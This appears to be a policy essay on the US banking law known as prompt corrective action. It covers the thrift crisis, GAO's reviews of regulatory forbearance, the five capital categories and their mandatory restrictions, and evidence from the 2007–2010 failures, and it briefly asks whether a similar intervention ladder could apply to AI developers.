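# Prompt corrective action ladders as a model for graduated intervention in AI development

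## Background: bank capital, regulators who waited, and the question for AI

Prompt corrective action is a part of US banking law that requires regulators to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls. Congress enacted it at the end of 1991. In *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act* (1998), Benston and Kaufman, the two economists whose proposal Congress adapted, count more than 2,000 failures of banks and savings institutions in the 1980s. The law is an example of an intervention ladder, a schedule in which each worsening level of an indicator brings stricter restrictions. Each level is a rung, and the measured value or finding that places a firm on a rung is its trigger. The idea appeals to people who worry that governments will act too late on artificial intelligence, but whether it would work there depends a good deal on what the bank ladder measures.

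### Capital and insolvency

Capital is what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes. A made-up bank with assets of $1,000 million, mostly loans, and debts of $920 million, mostly deposits, has $80 million in capital, which is the owners' stake. If some borrowers default and the loans lose $50 million in value, assets fall to $950 million, debts stay at $920 million, and capital drops to $30 million. The owners bear the whole loss, and depositors lose nothing. If the loans lost $90 million instead, the bank would own $910 million and owe $920 million. It would be insolvent, and somebody other than the owners would have to bear the last $10 million.

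A bank is insolvent once its capital falls below zero, but it can stay open for a long time unless someone intervenes. Depositors rarely all want their money in the same week, so the bank can keep meeting withdrawals as long as new deposits come in.

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its size in two ways. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, which for the made-up bank is 80/1,000, or 8 percent. The risk-based ratio divides capital by assets weighted for risk, so that a safe asset counts for less than a risky one. If $400 million of the bank's assets were government securities with a weight of zero, and the other $600 million were business loans with full weight, the risk-based ratio would be 80/600, or about 13 percent. Both kinds of ratio appear in *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.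 Until the end of 1990, US regulators required total capital of 6 percent of total assets. At the time, they were moving to an international standard of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets.

### Why the owners of a failing bank like long odds

Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. Congress introduced it in the 1930s, after thousands of banks had failed, and as intended, it largely stopped people from rushing to withdraw their savings at the first rumour of trouble. But those runs had also shut weak banks. A depositor with a government guarantee has little reason to ask what the bank does with the money. In its companion report on deposit insurance, GAO (1991) complained that risky and even insolvent banks could attract deposits from across the country just by offering a higher interest rate.

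This changes what the owners want. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a bank can enter a venture with an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $80 million. The venture loses $10 million on average, so it is a bad investment. The table shows how it affects two banks, one healthy and one already insolvent, if the insurer covers all their debts.

| $ million | Capital of 80 | Capital of −10 |
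|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake without the venture | 80 | 0 |
| Owners' stake if it succeeds | 140 | 50 |
| Owners' stake if it fails | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' average with the venture | 70 | 25 |
| Insurer's bill without the venture | 0 | 10 |
| Insurer's average bill with the venture | 0 | 45 |

The healthy bank's owners turn the venture down because they would be gambling with their own $80 million, but the insolvent bank's owners take it because they have nothing left to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It requires only limited liability (owners never have to pay in more than they invested) and depositors who do not mind the risk, so it can happen without fraud or stupidity.

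Weak banks behave this way less often than the textbook story suggests, according to Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*. They studied what US banks did after ranking in the worst tenth on two measures of financial strength at once, in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. On average, the banks shrank, cut dividends and lent less to their own executives. Outside a crisis, their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year. Even the banks that later failed had mostly been cutting back, but not enough to offset their losses.

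That is good evidence that not every failing bank gambles, but it does less to weaken the case for early intervention. The averages include the effect of whatever pressure regulators were already applying, and, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, some banks may gamble even if the typical one does not. A few such banks can cost an insurer a great deal if it lets them stay open and grow.

### The savings and loan crisis

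Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made home mortgages at rates fixed for up to thirty years. When interest rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Closing them in early 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion. The fund that insured thrift deposits, which was separate from the FDIC's fund for banks, held $6.3 billion.

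So the thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, could not afford to do its job. It chose forbearance, a regulator's decision not to act on a weakness it knows of. It also loosened its capital and accounting rules. It cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and carry the unrecorded part as an asset. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could book the shortfall as "goodwill", an intangible asset, and write it down over as long as forty years.

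The Board's enforcement powers depended on the official capital figure, so when it used these devices to inflate that figure, it also weakened its own ability to intervene. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent if goodwill and similar items were excluded from capital, but only 71 under the Board's own accounting rules.

Meanwhile Congress and several states had allowed thrifts to make much riskier loans. Thrift assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years. It paid roughly a percentage point more than commercial banks for large deposits, and it failed in March 1984. The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion.

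The difference between $160 billion and $25 billion somewhat overstates the cost of waiting. The $25 billion rests on a rough assumption that the insolvent thrifts owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth, and the later bill includes thrifts that were sound in 1983 but failed in the property slump. A fairer comparison follows the same institutions through time. *Capital forbearance and thrifts*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, does this for the 996 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s, and also finds that closing them late cost significantly more than closing them promptly would have.

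Benston and Kaufman give the Board's reasons for waiting, and most of them are not foolish. The Board had more troubled thrifts than it could handle and too little money to close them. Admitting the problem would have enlarged the federal deficit and might have set off runs. The losses could also have reversed on their own if interest rates fell. Rates did fall after 1982, and some insolvent thrifts recovered.

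Troubled thrifts also stayed open for less respectable reasons. Thrifts and their trade association gave money to members of Congress to keep them open. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* argues that keeping losses off the insurance fund's books protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. Writing as the bills came in, Thomas Woodward, an economist on the staff of the House Budget Committee, thought some advocates of forbearance wanted to postpone the costs "so that they will be incurred on someone else's watch" (Woodward, 1993). A regulator who closes a bank is held responsible for an immediate loss. If the regulator waits, the bank might recover, and if it doesn't, a successor may have to explain the loss. This gives the regulator the same incentive to gamble as the insolvent owner the regulator is supposed to stop.

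### GAO's 72 banks

All this could be blamed on an insurer with no money and a regulator too close to its industry, so commercial banks, whose three federal regulators were stronger agencies, are the better test. Those regulators had problems too. *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, another chapter of the same FDIC history, reports that the number of federal and state bank examiners fell by 14 percent between 1979 and 1984, and that the average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. But when examiners did visit a bank, they usually found what was wrong.

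For its review, GAO's staff drew a random sample of 72 banks from the files of regulators' offices in San Francisco, Chicago and Dallas. All 72 were having trouble meeting capital standards in January 1988, and the staff followed each until September 1990. In 38 cases, the regulators had grounds for a stronger measure than the one they used, and GAO concluded that they should have used the stronger measure in 37 of them.

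The regulators preferred to work with cooperative managers, and they gave banks the benefit of the doubt. In 14 cases they cited new capital that had just arrived or was on its way, but capital did not improve at 11 of those banks. Twenty-eight banks had been ignoring an existing enforcement action, for an average of 20 months and as long as 46.

One bank's file illustrates the delay. In October 1987 examiners found reckless lending and speculative property ventures, but capital was above 13 percent and the bank had a new president, so the regulators settled for a resolution by its board. Eleven months later capital was 5.84 percent and assets had grown from $75 million to over $115 million. The regulators sought a legally binding order, but after the bank contested it, they accepted an informal agreement that the bank would raise about $4 million. It raised just over $2 million. By January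 1990 capital had fallen to 4.83 percent and the bank was still growing.

Banks tended to do better when regulators acted forcefully. Regulators had used the strongest available measure at 15 of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem, and had held back at 14 of the 20 that did neither. The association is statistically significant, but GAO cautioned that it could not prove stronger action would have changed the outcome. Regulators may have gone easy on banks that were beyond help anyway. When GAO looked only at whether banks corrected the underlying problem, the link with forceful action was no longer significant.

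GAO's more lasting finding was that capital is a "valid, but lagging" indicator, meaning that it moves after a bank's underlying condition has already worsened, unlike a leading indicator, which moves early enough to leave time to act. At these banks, weak management tended to lead to careless lending, then bad loans, then poor earnings, which depleted capital. Examiners had reported serious earnings problems at 71 percent of the banks, and serious loan problems at 61 percent, at least a year before the date GAO used to draw its sample. Yet regulators waited for capital to fall because it was the only measure with an industry-wide standard in regulation.

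GAO wanted Congress to require "tripwires", the first of which would catch bad controls and bad loans before capital began to fall. All three agencies agreed that regulators should look beyond capital, but they objected to the tripwires because they doubted that management quality could be quantified and worried that the tripwires would not account for each bank's circumstances. GAO answered that suitable measures could be found, and that regulators could still waive an action if they justified doing so in writing.

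### Binding the regulator in advance

George Benston and George Kaufman had arrived at a similar idea by thinking about incentives. They called it structured early intervention and resolution, and developed it in a 1986–87 project of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Their version uses capital as its only measure, and they offered its percentages as examples.

| Capital as a share of assets | What the regulator does |
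|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | Checks for honest reporting, fraud and recklessness, and otherwise leaves the bank alone |
| 6 to 10 percent | Monitors more closely; may limit growth, stop dividends or demand a plan to rebuild capital |
| 3 to 6 percent | Must suspend dividends, restrict deposit rates and impose other harsher measures |
| Below 3 percent | Must quickly sell, merge or liquidate the bank |

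The made-up bank from earlier, with its 8 percent ratio, would be in the second row. After the $50 million loss, its ratio would be 3.2 percent, and one more bad month could close it.

The most important feature of the scheme is the step from "may" to "must". The measures in the second row are discretionary, which leaves room for judgement, but below 6 percent they become mandatory. Benston and Kaufman argue that deposit insurance had moved the power to decide when a bank closes from depositors to regulators, and that regulators had used it badly. A fixed rule leaves lobbyists much less to ask for. Bankers also know in advance what will follow if capital keeps falling, so even the discretionary measures carry a threat. And several modest steps are more credible than one drastic step, which a regulator can always find a reason to put off.

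Closing a bank while it still has 3 percent capital, before its owners have lost everything, is less harsh than it looks. The owners get back any money left over, and they could have put in more capital beforehand if they believed the bank was worth saving. The insurer should lose little except after a massive fraud, poor monitoring or a sudden collapse in asset values.

The best argument against a rule is that it will sometimes shut a bank that would have recovered, as some thrifts did when interest rates fell. That is a real drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on how well regulators can tell in advance which banks will recover, and their record with the 14 banks awaiting new capital is not encouraging.

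A rule also does nothing until its trigger is met. If capital lags behind losses, mandatory measures will come too late even when regulators apply them on schedule. Benston and Kaufman wanted to fix this by valuing assets at market prices, so that capital would fall when the loss happened. GAO wanted earlier triggers of a different kind. Congress adopted a modified form of the scheme, and capital remained the main trigger.

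### The question for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time; some laws define it by the computation used in training. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as access limits, monitoring and security. Developers also use their models internally, often before any release, so the danger can begin before a product launch.

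Some of the incentives in AI development look similar to those in banking. A developer that continues after a warning sign keeps the profits if nothing goes wrong, but other people would bear much of the harm if something did. A regulator who halts the work causes losses that everyone can see, to prevent a harm that may never come. AI regulators would probably be at least as inclined to wait as the ones who supervised thrifts.

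The comparison gets difficult because AI developers have no equivalent of bank capital, a sum of money that roughly indicates how much more can go wrong before outsiders start to pay. Evaluations measure what a model can do and safeguard tests examine what would stop it, but nobody can subtract one from the other to get a cushion in dollars. Could a legislature still schedule restrictions on AI developers in advance, as Congress did for banks, and on what measure? Bank regulators at least had warning from examination reports a year or more before capital fell. An AI ladder would need a measure that gives warning that early, and a regulator required to act on it.

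## Laying out the rungs: what US bank law requires at each capital level

Congress put its ladder in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The ladder took effect in December 1992 and covers every bank and thrift with federally insured deposits. Congress named five categories of bank and attached restrictions to them, but left regulators to set most of the numbers. Under the U.S. Code, a bank is "well capitalized" if it "significantly exceeds" the required minimum on each measure of capital, and regulators decide how much is significant.

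Congress limited where regulators could set the bottom rung. The threshold must be tangible equity (roughly, the owners' stake without intangible items such as goodwill) of at least 2 percent of total assets, and no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. That minimum is 4 percent, so regulators could choose anything from 2 to 2.6 percent, and they chose 2 percent.

### The five categories and their thresholds

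The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal thrifts. The Federal Reserve supervises state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other state banks. Each agency has its own regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The table gives the OCC's thresholds as of July 2026, from *Capital measures and capital categories*. The Federal Reserve's thresholds, in *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, are the same. The FDIC's minimum ratios, in *Minimum capital requirements*, match the "adequately capitalized" row.

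| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Common equity tier 1, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 8 or more | 6.5 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 6 or more | 4.5 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 | Below 6 | Below 4.5 | Below 4 |
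| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 | Below 4 | Below 3 | Below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three measures differ in what counts as capital. Common equity tier 1 is the strictest and consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some kinds of preferred stock. Total capital also includes weaker forms of capital, such as debt that ranks behind other creditors' claims. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with average total assets.

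To be classed as well capitalized or adequately capitalized, a bank must pass every capital test for that category. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) gives the example of a bank with total capital of 9 percent, tier 1 capital of 6 percent and a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent, which is undercapitalized because of its leverage ratio alone.

A few special rules supplement the table. The largest banks also need a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 3 percent, which takes into account some commitments that ordinary total assets leave out. Some small banks may use a single, simpler leverage test, and those that pass it count as well capitalized. A bank under a formal order to maintain a specific capital level counts as only adequately capitalized, even if its ratios are excellent.

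Older tables are still in circulation, so anyone copying these numbers should check the date. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists tier 1 thresholds of 6, 4 and 3 percent and has no column for common equity. Regulators raised those thresholds and added a common equity measure in 2013, when they adopted the international standards known as Basel III. The main thresholds for total capital and leverage have not changed since 1992, although top-rated banks were once allowed a leverage ratio of 3 percent.

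The regulators last amended these rules in December 2025. An older text of the Federal Reserve's rule, BankersOnline's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, includes an extra leverage measure for banks owned by the largest banking groups. The 2026 text does not include that measure. Congress last amended section 38 in 2010, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*.

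### What must happen, and what may

Some mandatory actions bind the bank directly, while others bind its regulator. The table lists what each rung adds to the one above.

| Category | What the bank must do | What the regulator must do | What the regulator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | Pay no dividend that would leave it undercapitalized | Nothing extra | Downgrade it for unsafe practices |
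| Adequately capitalized | Take no brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver | Nothing extra | Apply some of the next row's restrictions for unsafe practices |
| Undercapitalized | Stop dividends; submit a capital restoration plan; stop growing; get approval for acquisitions, branches and new business | Monitor it closely; reject unrealistic plans | Take any action from the menu described below |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Get approval for executives' bonuses and raises | Take at least one action from the menu, with a presumption in favour of three | Take more of them |
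| Critically undercapitalized | Get FDIC approval for unusual transactions; generally stop paying subordinated debt after 60 days | Close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless the FDIC agrees to a better course | Propose that other course |

A regulator can make a bank sell new shares or, if there are already legal grounds for seizing it, merge with another institution. It can cap the bank's deposit rates at those common in the region, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, or make the bank shrink or end a risky activity. It can order a new election of directors, or dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. It can make the bank sell a subsidiary, or make a parent company sell the bank. It can also order any other action that it thinks would work better.

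By default, the regulator must impose three measures on a significantly undercapitalized bank: a sale of shares or a merger, limits on dealings with affiliates, and limits on deposit rates. It may omit any of these only if it determines in writing that the measure would not serve the purpose of section 38, which is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund.

The statute makes dismissing managers one option among many, so it is not on that shorter list. Some summaries suggest otherwise. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve (the agencies' internal auditors), lists it among the mandatory actions. A dismissed manager can appeal within ten days but has to prove that staying on would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

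The bank's own duties apply without any order from the regulator. To impose an action from the menu, the regulator has to issue a directive, which is a legally enforceable order, or use another of its enforcement powers. The inspectors general counted 91 such directives issued between January 2006 and March 2010.

Banks can contest a directive. In one case that GAO reviewed, the FDIC disagreed with a bank about the value of its assets and judged it significantly undercapitalized in January 2002. In March the FDIC notified the bank that it intended to issue a directive, and the bank appealed. The FDIC accepted the bank's capital plan in May and withdrew the notice in June, by which time the bank was adequately capitalized.

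### A worked example

A made-up bank has assets of $1,000 million, risk-weighted assets of $500 million and capital of $80 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that all of the bank's capital is common equity and all of its losses come from loans with a 100% risk weight, so each loss reduces capital, total assets and risk-weighted assets by the same amount. It also uses year-end assets instead of average assets.

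| Capital, $ million | Total assets, $ million | Leverage ratio | Risk-based ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 8.0% | 16.0% | Well capitalized |
| 50 | 970 | 5.2% | 10.6% | Well capitalized |
| 40 | 960 | 4.2% | 8.7% | Adequately capitalized |
| 30 | 950 | 3.2% | 6.7% | Undercapitalized |
| 25 | 945 | 2.6% | 5.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 15 | 935 | 1.6% | 3.4% | Critically undercapitalized |

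**With $50 million of capital left**, the bank has lost more than a third of its capital but is still well capitalized, though another $2 million of losses would change that. Section 38 would let it pay its owners a dividend of about $11 million, because it would still meet the minimum ratios afterwards, but other capital rules might prevent the payment.

At **capital of 40**, half the bank's capital is gone. The main new restriction, from section 29 of the same Act, is on brokered deposits, which are large sums that a broker splits among many banks for its customers. A troubled bank can use them to grow very quickly, so the bank now needs the FDIC's permission to take or renew them.

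**At a capital level of 30**, the bank is undercapitalized, and most of the mandatory actions begin. It must stop paying dividends and keep its average assets at or below the previous quarter's level. It may grow only under an accepted plan, and only if its ratio of equity to assets is rising fast enough.

The bank generally has 45 days to submit its capital restoration plan, and the regulator generally has another 60 to rule on it, so three and a half months can pass before a plan is in force. In this example, the bank could return to a 4 percent leverage ratio by raising about $8.3 million in new capital. Without new capital, it would have to shed $200 million of assets, more than a fifth of its total.

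The regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and does not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan. The company's liability is limited to the lesser of 5 percent of the bank's assets when it became undercapitalized ($47.5 million here) and the amount needed to restore the required ratios when the bank breaks the plan. If this bank broke its plan when its capital had fallen to $25 million, the company's liability would be about $13 million.

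**Capital of 25.** The bank is significantly undercapitalized, and its regulator must impose at least one measure from the menu. The bank cannot give senior executives a bonus or a raise without written approval. An undercapitalized bank with capital of 30 must be treated the same way if it fails to submit an acceptable plan or materially fails to carry one out.

With $15 million of capital on its books, the bank is critically undercapitalized, and the regulator has 90 days to act. If the books already reflect all of the bank's losses, the regulator can close it before the insurer has to pay anything.

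Georgia Community Bank, a real thrift, went through something similar. In April 2004, about five months before it became undercapitalized, its then regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, made it sign an agreement about bad assets and weak management. At the end of September the regulator demanded a new capital plan and imposed other requirements. By February 2005 the thrift and the regulator both accepted that only a merger or sale would solve the problem. The regulator issued a directive in March, and the thrift merged into another institution in July.

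### The 90-day rule and its exceptions

When a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who sells or liquidates the bank, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. The regulator needs the FDIC's agreement to appoint a conservator.

The regulator can choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that course would better serve the purpose of section 38. That decision expires after at most 90 days. The regulator must then appoint a receiver or conservator, or make a new decision and get the FDIC's agreement again.

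The ordinary exceptions run out after roughly a year. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level.

Even then, the bank can stay open if it meets several conditions. It must have positive net worth and be substantially complying with an approved plan that requires steady improvement in its capital. It must be profitable, or have rising earnings that the regulator expects to last, and must be reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the regulator and the chair of the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Officials would probably be reluctant to certify a bank that might fail soon afterwards.

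Regulators took the deadline seriously during the financial crisis. The inspectors general counted 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Officials told the inspectors general that the fixed deadline helped because it was easy for state regulators and bankers to understand.

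### Acting before capital falls

Section 38(g) lets a regulator treat a bank as though it were one category lower, even if its capital has not changed. The regulator can do this if the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if examiners most recently rated its asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity less than satisfactory and the bank has not corrected the problem. The Federal Reserve can also use a poor rating for sensitivity to market risk. These five areas and capital make up the CAMELS rating, and examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5.

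The regulator's power under section 38(g) is limited. A well capitalized bank that is reclassified as adequately capitalized mainly loses unrestricted access to brokered deposits. An adequately capitalized bank may face restrictions on growth and acquisitions, but the regulator cannot use section 38(g) to demand a capital restoration plan. The regulator also cannot move a significantly undercapitalized bank into the critical category, so terrible management alone never triggers the 90-day deadline.

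GAO reported in 2007 that the OCC had reclassified banks only twice since 1992 and the other regulators never had. Regulators had used section 38 to dismiss managers only seven times, and the FDIC was responsible for six of those dismissals. Reclassifying a bank requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Regulators preferred cease-and-desist orders, which they could use at any capital level and often obtain faster, especially if the bank consented. They also said that talking informally with the board often persuaded problem managers to resign, but nobody had data on how often that worked.

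The preference for other tools is reasonable as long as regulators use them in time. They did not at First National Bank of Keystone, which expanded into high-risk lending and failed in 1999. Treasury's inspector general found that if the OCC had downgraded Keystone after an examination in late 1997, it could have restricted brokered deposits six months before capital showed serious signs of decline. The restrictions took effect in June 1998. The inspector general was unsure that earlier restrictions would have helped, since Keystone deliberately violated these.

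Section 39 offers another route. In 1991 Congress told regulators to write standards for how banks are run, covering matters such as internal controls, lending practices and asset growth. It also wanted numerical limits, including a maximum ratio of doubtful assets to capital and a minimum level of earnings, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Standards for safety and soundness*. If a bank missed a standard, the regulator would have to demand a plan to fix the problem. This arrangement was fairly close to the early tripwires GAO had recommended.

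In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical limits and let regulators issue the standards as guidelines instead of regulations. The agencies chose guidelines, so when a bank fails a standard, its regulator "may" require a plan but does not have to. If the standard were set by regulation, the law says the regulator "shall" require one.

If a regulator demands a plan under section 39, the bank generally has 30 days to submit one. If the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the regulator must order it to correct the problem and can limit its growth or require more capital. For certain standards, the regulator must impose at least one such restriction if the bank is new, has recently changed hands or has been growing extraordinarily fast. That requirement is sensible after the thrift crisis, but it applies only if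 the regulator has chosen to demand a plan.

According to GAO, three of the four regulators took 647 actions under section 39 between 1995 and 2005. Most of these actions either enforced particular requirements, such as preparing computers for the year 2000, or involved banks whose managers were willing to cooperate. The fourth regulator, the Federal Reserve, never used section 39. From January 2006 to March 2010, 1,122 banks were on the regulators' problem list at some point. During that period, the OCC asked 21 banks for plans under section 39, and the FDIC used the section twice, the second time for 15 banks that belonged to one troubled company.

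Regulators told the inspectors general that one reason they preferred not to use this tool was that, once they started, they would have to issue a formal order if the bank failed to deliver. This should worry anyone designing a ladder, because Congress had wanted to bind regulators to act, and they avoided the tool because it bound them.

### Why Congress combined duty with discretion

Section 38 makes forbearance harder. The automatic restrictions stop a weak bank from paying out its remaining capital or growing rapidly while officials consider what to do. At lower capital levels, a regulator who wants to spare a bank must explain why in writing. At the lowest level, the regulator must also persuade the FDIC, which would bear the cost if the bank's condition got worse.

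The discretionary actions exist because banks get into trouble in different ways. One bank may need to replace a reckless chief executive, while another may need to stop making property loans because it already has too many. Congress could not list the right remedy for every case, so it required some action and left the choice to regulators who could examine the bank.

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate why, review how the regulator supervised the bank and applied section 38, and recommend how to prevent another such loss. The regulator must release the report to anyone who requests it, with limited redactions.

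The duties are concentrated at the lower rungs, however. Regulators have ample power to restrain a reckless bank while its capital is high, but section 38 allows them to wait until the bank is undercapitalized.

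## Judging the results: did US intervention come in time?

For fifteen years, regulators had little need to use the ladder. The number of undercapitalized banks and thrifts fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and no bank or thrift failed between June 2004 and January 2007, according to GAO's 2007 report on prompt corrective action. Then the property market collapsed, and more than 300 banks failed from 2007 to 2010. The deposit insurance fund fell from about $50 billion to a deficit of almost $21 billion.

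Regulators mostly did what section 38 required, and the fund still lost heavily. It is harder to tell whether the fund would have lost even more without the ladder, and whether regulators failed to notice trouble or failed to act on it. Most of the evidence comes from two 2011 audits, one that Congress ordered from GAO and one by the inspectors general of the banking agencies.

### What happened to 569 banks

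GAO tracked the banks that fell into any of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. It left out 13 institutions that stayed open with special government assistance. The table shows the status of the other 569 at the end of the period.

| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
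| Merged or wound up at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, with neither problem | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the three categories.

The 223 banks in the second row could still have failed or survived. The FDIC told GAO that it expected most of the banks on its problem list to survive. The inspectors general studied 489 undercapitalized banks over a slightly different period, allowed at least nine months for outcomes to emerge, and found that 60 percent had failed. Some of GAO's 223 therefore probably failed later.

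Nearly half of the 270 failed banks GAO reviewed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed. Many had skipped rungs, with 69 entering the ladder as significantly undercapitalized and 39 as critically undercapitalized. The inspectors general found that only 22 of the 108 failed banks they examined had passed through all three of the lowest categories, while 20 had dropped straight from one of the top two categories to the bottom one. Three of the four regulators told GAO that banks with sudden funding problems often failed before their capital fell far enough to trigger action, as Silicon Valley Bank would in 2023.

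The median failed bank became undercapitalized 107 days before it failed. A capital restoration plan, the main remedy at the "undercapitalized" rung, can take 105 days to submit and approve, so a typical failing bank could have closed by the time its plan was due to start.

### Did the ladder make failures cheaper?

GAO compared the fund's losses on the two groups of failed banks, as a share of the banks' assets. The median loss was 27.7 percent for banks that had entered the three lowest categories and 29.1 percent for the 25 that had not. The average loss was higher for the first group, at 28.0 percent compared with 25.6 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

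A plain comparison like this could mislead if one group had worse loans to begin with, so GAO estimated the loss again, holding constant each bank's bad loans, deposits and easily sold securities. In three versions of the calculation, banks that had been through the ladder cost the fund about 3, 1 and 1 percentage points less. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

That is weak evidence that the ladder did nothing. The banks that went through it had almost $1 billion of assets on average, so cutting losses by 3 percentage points of assets would save nearly $30 million per bank. GAO could easily have missed a saving of that size because it compared them with only 25 other banks, whose losses ranged from zero to 61 percent of assets.

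A more basic problem is that all 295 failed banks were subject to the same law, including the 25 that failed before their reported capital fell far enough to trigger action. At best, GAO's comparison measures whether a spell on the lower rungs shortly before failure reduces the cost of the failure. Because the sample includes only failed banks, it leaves out any bank that avoided failure by building up extra capital in 2005 to stay clear of the triggers, or by finding a buyer in 2009 because its regulator insisted.

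Suppose 60 weak banks, each with $1 billion of assets, would fail without a ladder. With one, the 20 least troubled banks survive, and the other 40 still fail but with slightly smaller losses.

| | Without a ladder | With a ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 20 fail, losing 10% of assets each | None fail |
| Severe cases | 40 fail, losing 35% of assets each | 40 fail, losing 33% of assets each |
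| Average loss per failed bank | 26.7% of assets | 33% of assets |
| Total loss | $16 billion | $13.2 billion |

The ladder helps every bank in the example and saves $2.8 billion, yet the average failure looks more expensive.

Comparisons between decades have the same weakness. The inspectors general found that failures from 2006 to 2010 cost 25 percent of assets, against about 21 percent from 1980 to 1994. For commercial banks alone, the rate more than doubled, from 11 to 25 percent. The ladder may have raised the later rate by preventing some of the cheaper failures, but the severity of the property crash is a more obvious explanation. The FDIC also warned that its estimates for the later period could change over the next five to ten years.

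The banks that dropped out of the sample can also make the ladder look better than it was, because some of the 46 that merged or wound up cheaply, and some of the 30 that recovered, would have done so without section 38. A fair test would take banks that looked equally weak at an early date and compare those that faced mandatory restrictions with those that didn't, whether or not they later failed. Neither audit does this, and it would be difficult because Congress applied the ladder to every insured bank at once.

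So the record of failed banks can't show that prompt corrective action (PCA) was useless, but it does show that PCA failed in its main purpose. Closing banks while they still had capital was meant to spare the insurance fund, yet all 270 failures cost the fund money. The Federal Reserve conceded in its reply to GAO that PCA is "not effective in preventing cost" to the fund, although it thought the orderly closures limited that cost in the long run.

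### What the ladder achieved

Banks held more capital after 1991. GAO's 2007 report found that the share of institutions with capital above the "well capitalized" minimum rose from 84 percent in 1992 to 94 percent in 2005. FDIC officials said that banks often keep a margin above the thresholds to avoid the mandatory restrictions. In a survey for GAO's 2011 study, 27 of 28 regulators, researchers and bankers agreed that PCA gives banks a reason to avoid or fix capital shortfalls.

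Factors other than the ladder contributed to the increase. A strong economy was producing profits that banks could add to capital. The 1991 Act also required annual examinations, and the average gap between examinations had already shrunk from its 1986 peak to 373 days by 1992.

In those calm years the lower rungs seem to have worked roughly as Congress intended. GAO examined 18 institutions that regulators had put through PCA between 2001 and 2005, and 15 survived, merged or closed without costing the fund anything. GAO didn't choose the 18 at random, so the proportion may not be typical, and a troubled bank finds a buyer more easily in a boom. Still, the results were much better than in the years that followed.

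The clearest improvement was that regulators largely ended the worst practice of the thrift crisis, which was leaving banks open after their own books showed them to be insolvent. One quarter before failure, the median institution that failed between 1980 and 1994 had equity of −1.03 percent of assets, compared with +1.76 percent in the later crisis.

Federal regulators told GAO that the law especially helped state authorities. State officials often came under heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, and few had closed one since the early 1990s. Section 38 gave them the authority and a set of steps to follow. The 90-day deadline also gave the FDIC time to show a failing bank to potential buyers, and its officials believed buyers bid more as a result. The FDIC sold 254 of the 270 failed banks to healthier ones and paid depositors directly in the other 16 cases.

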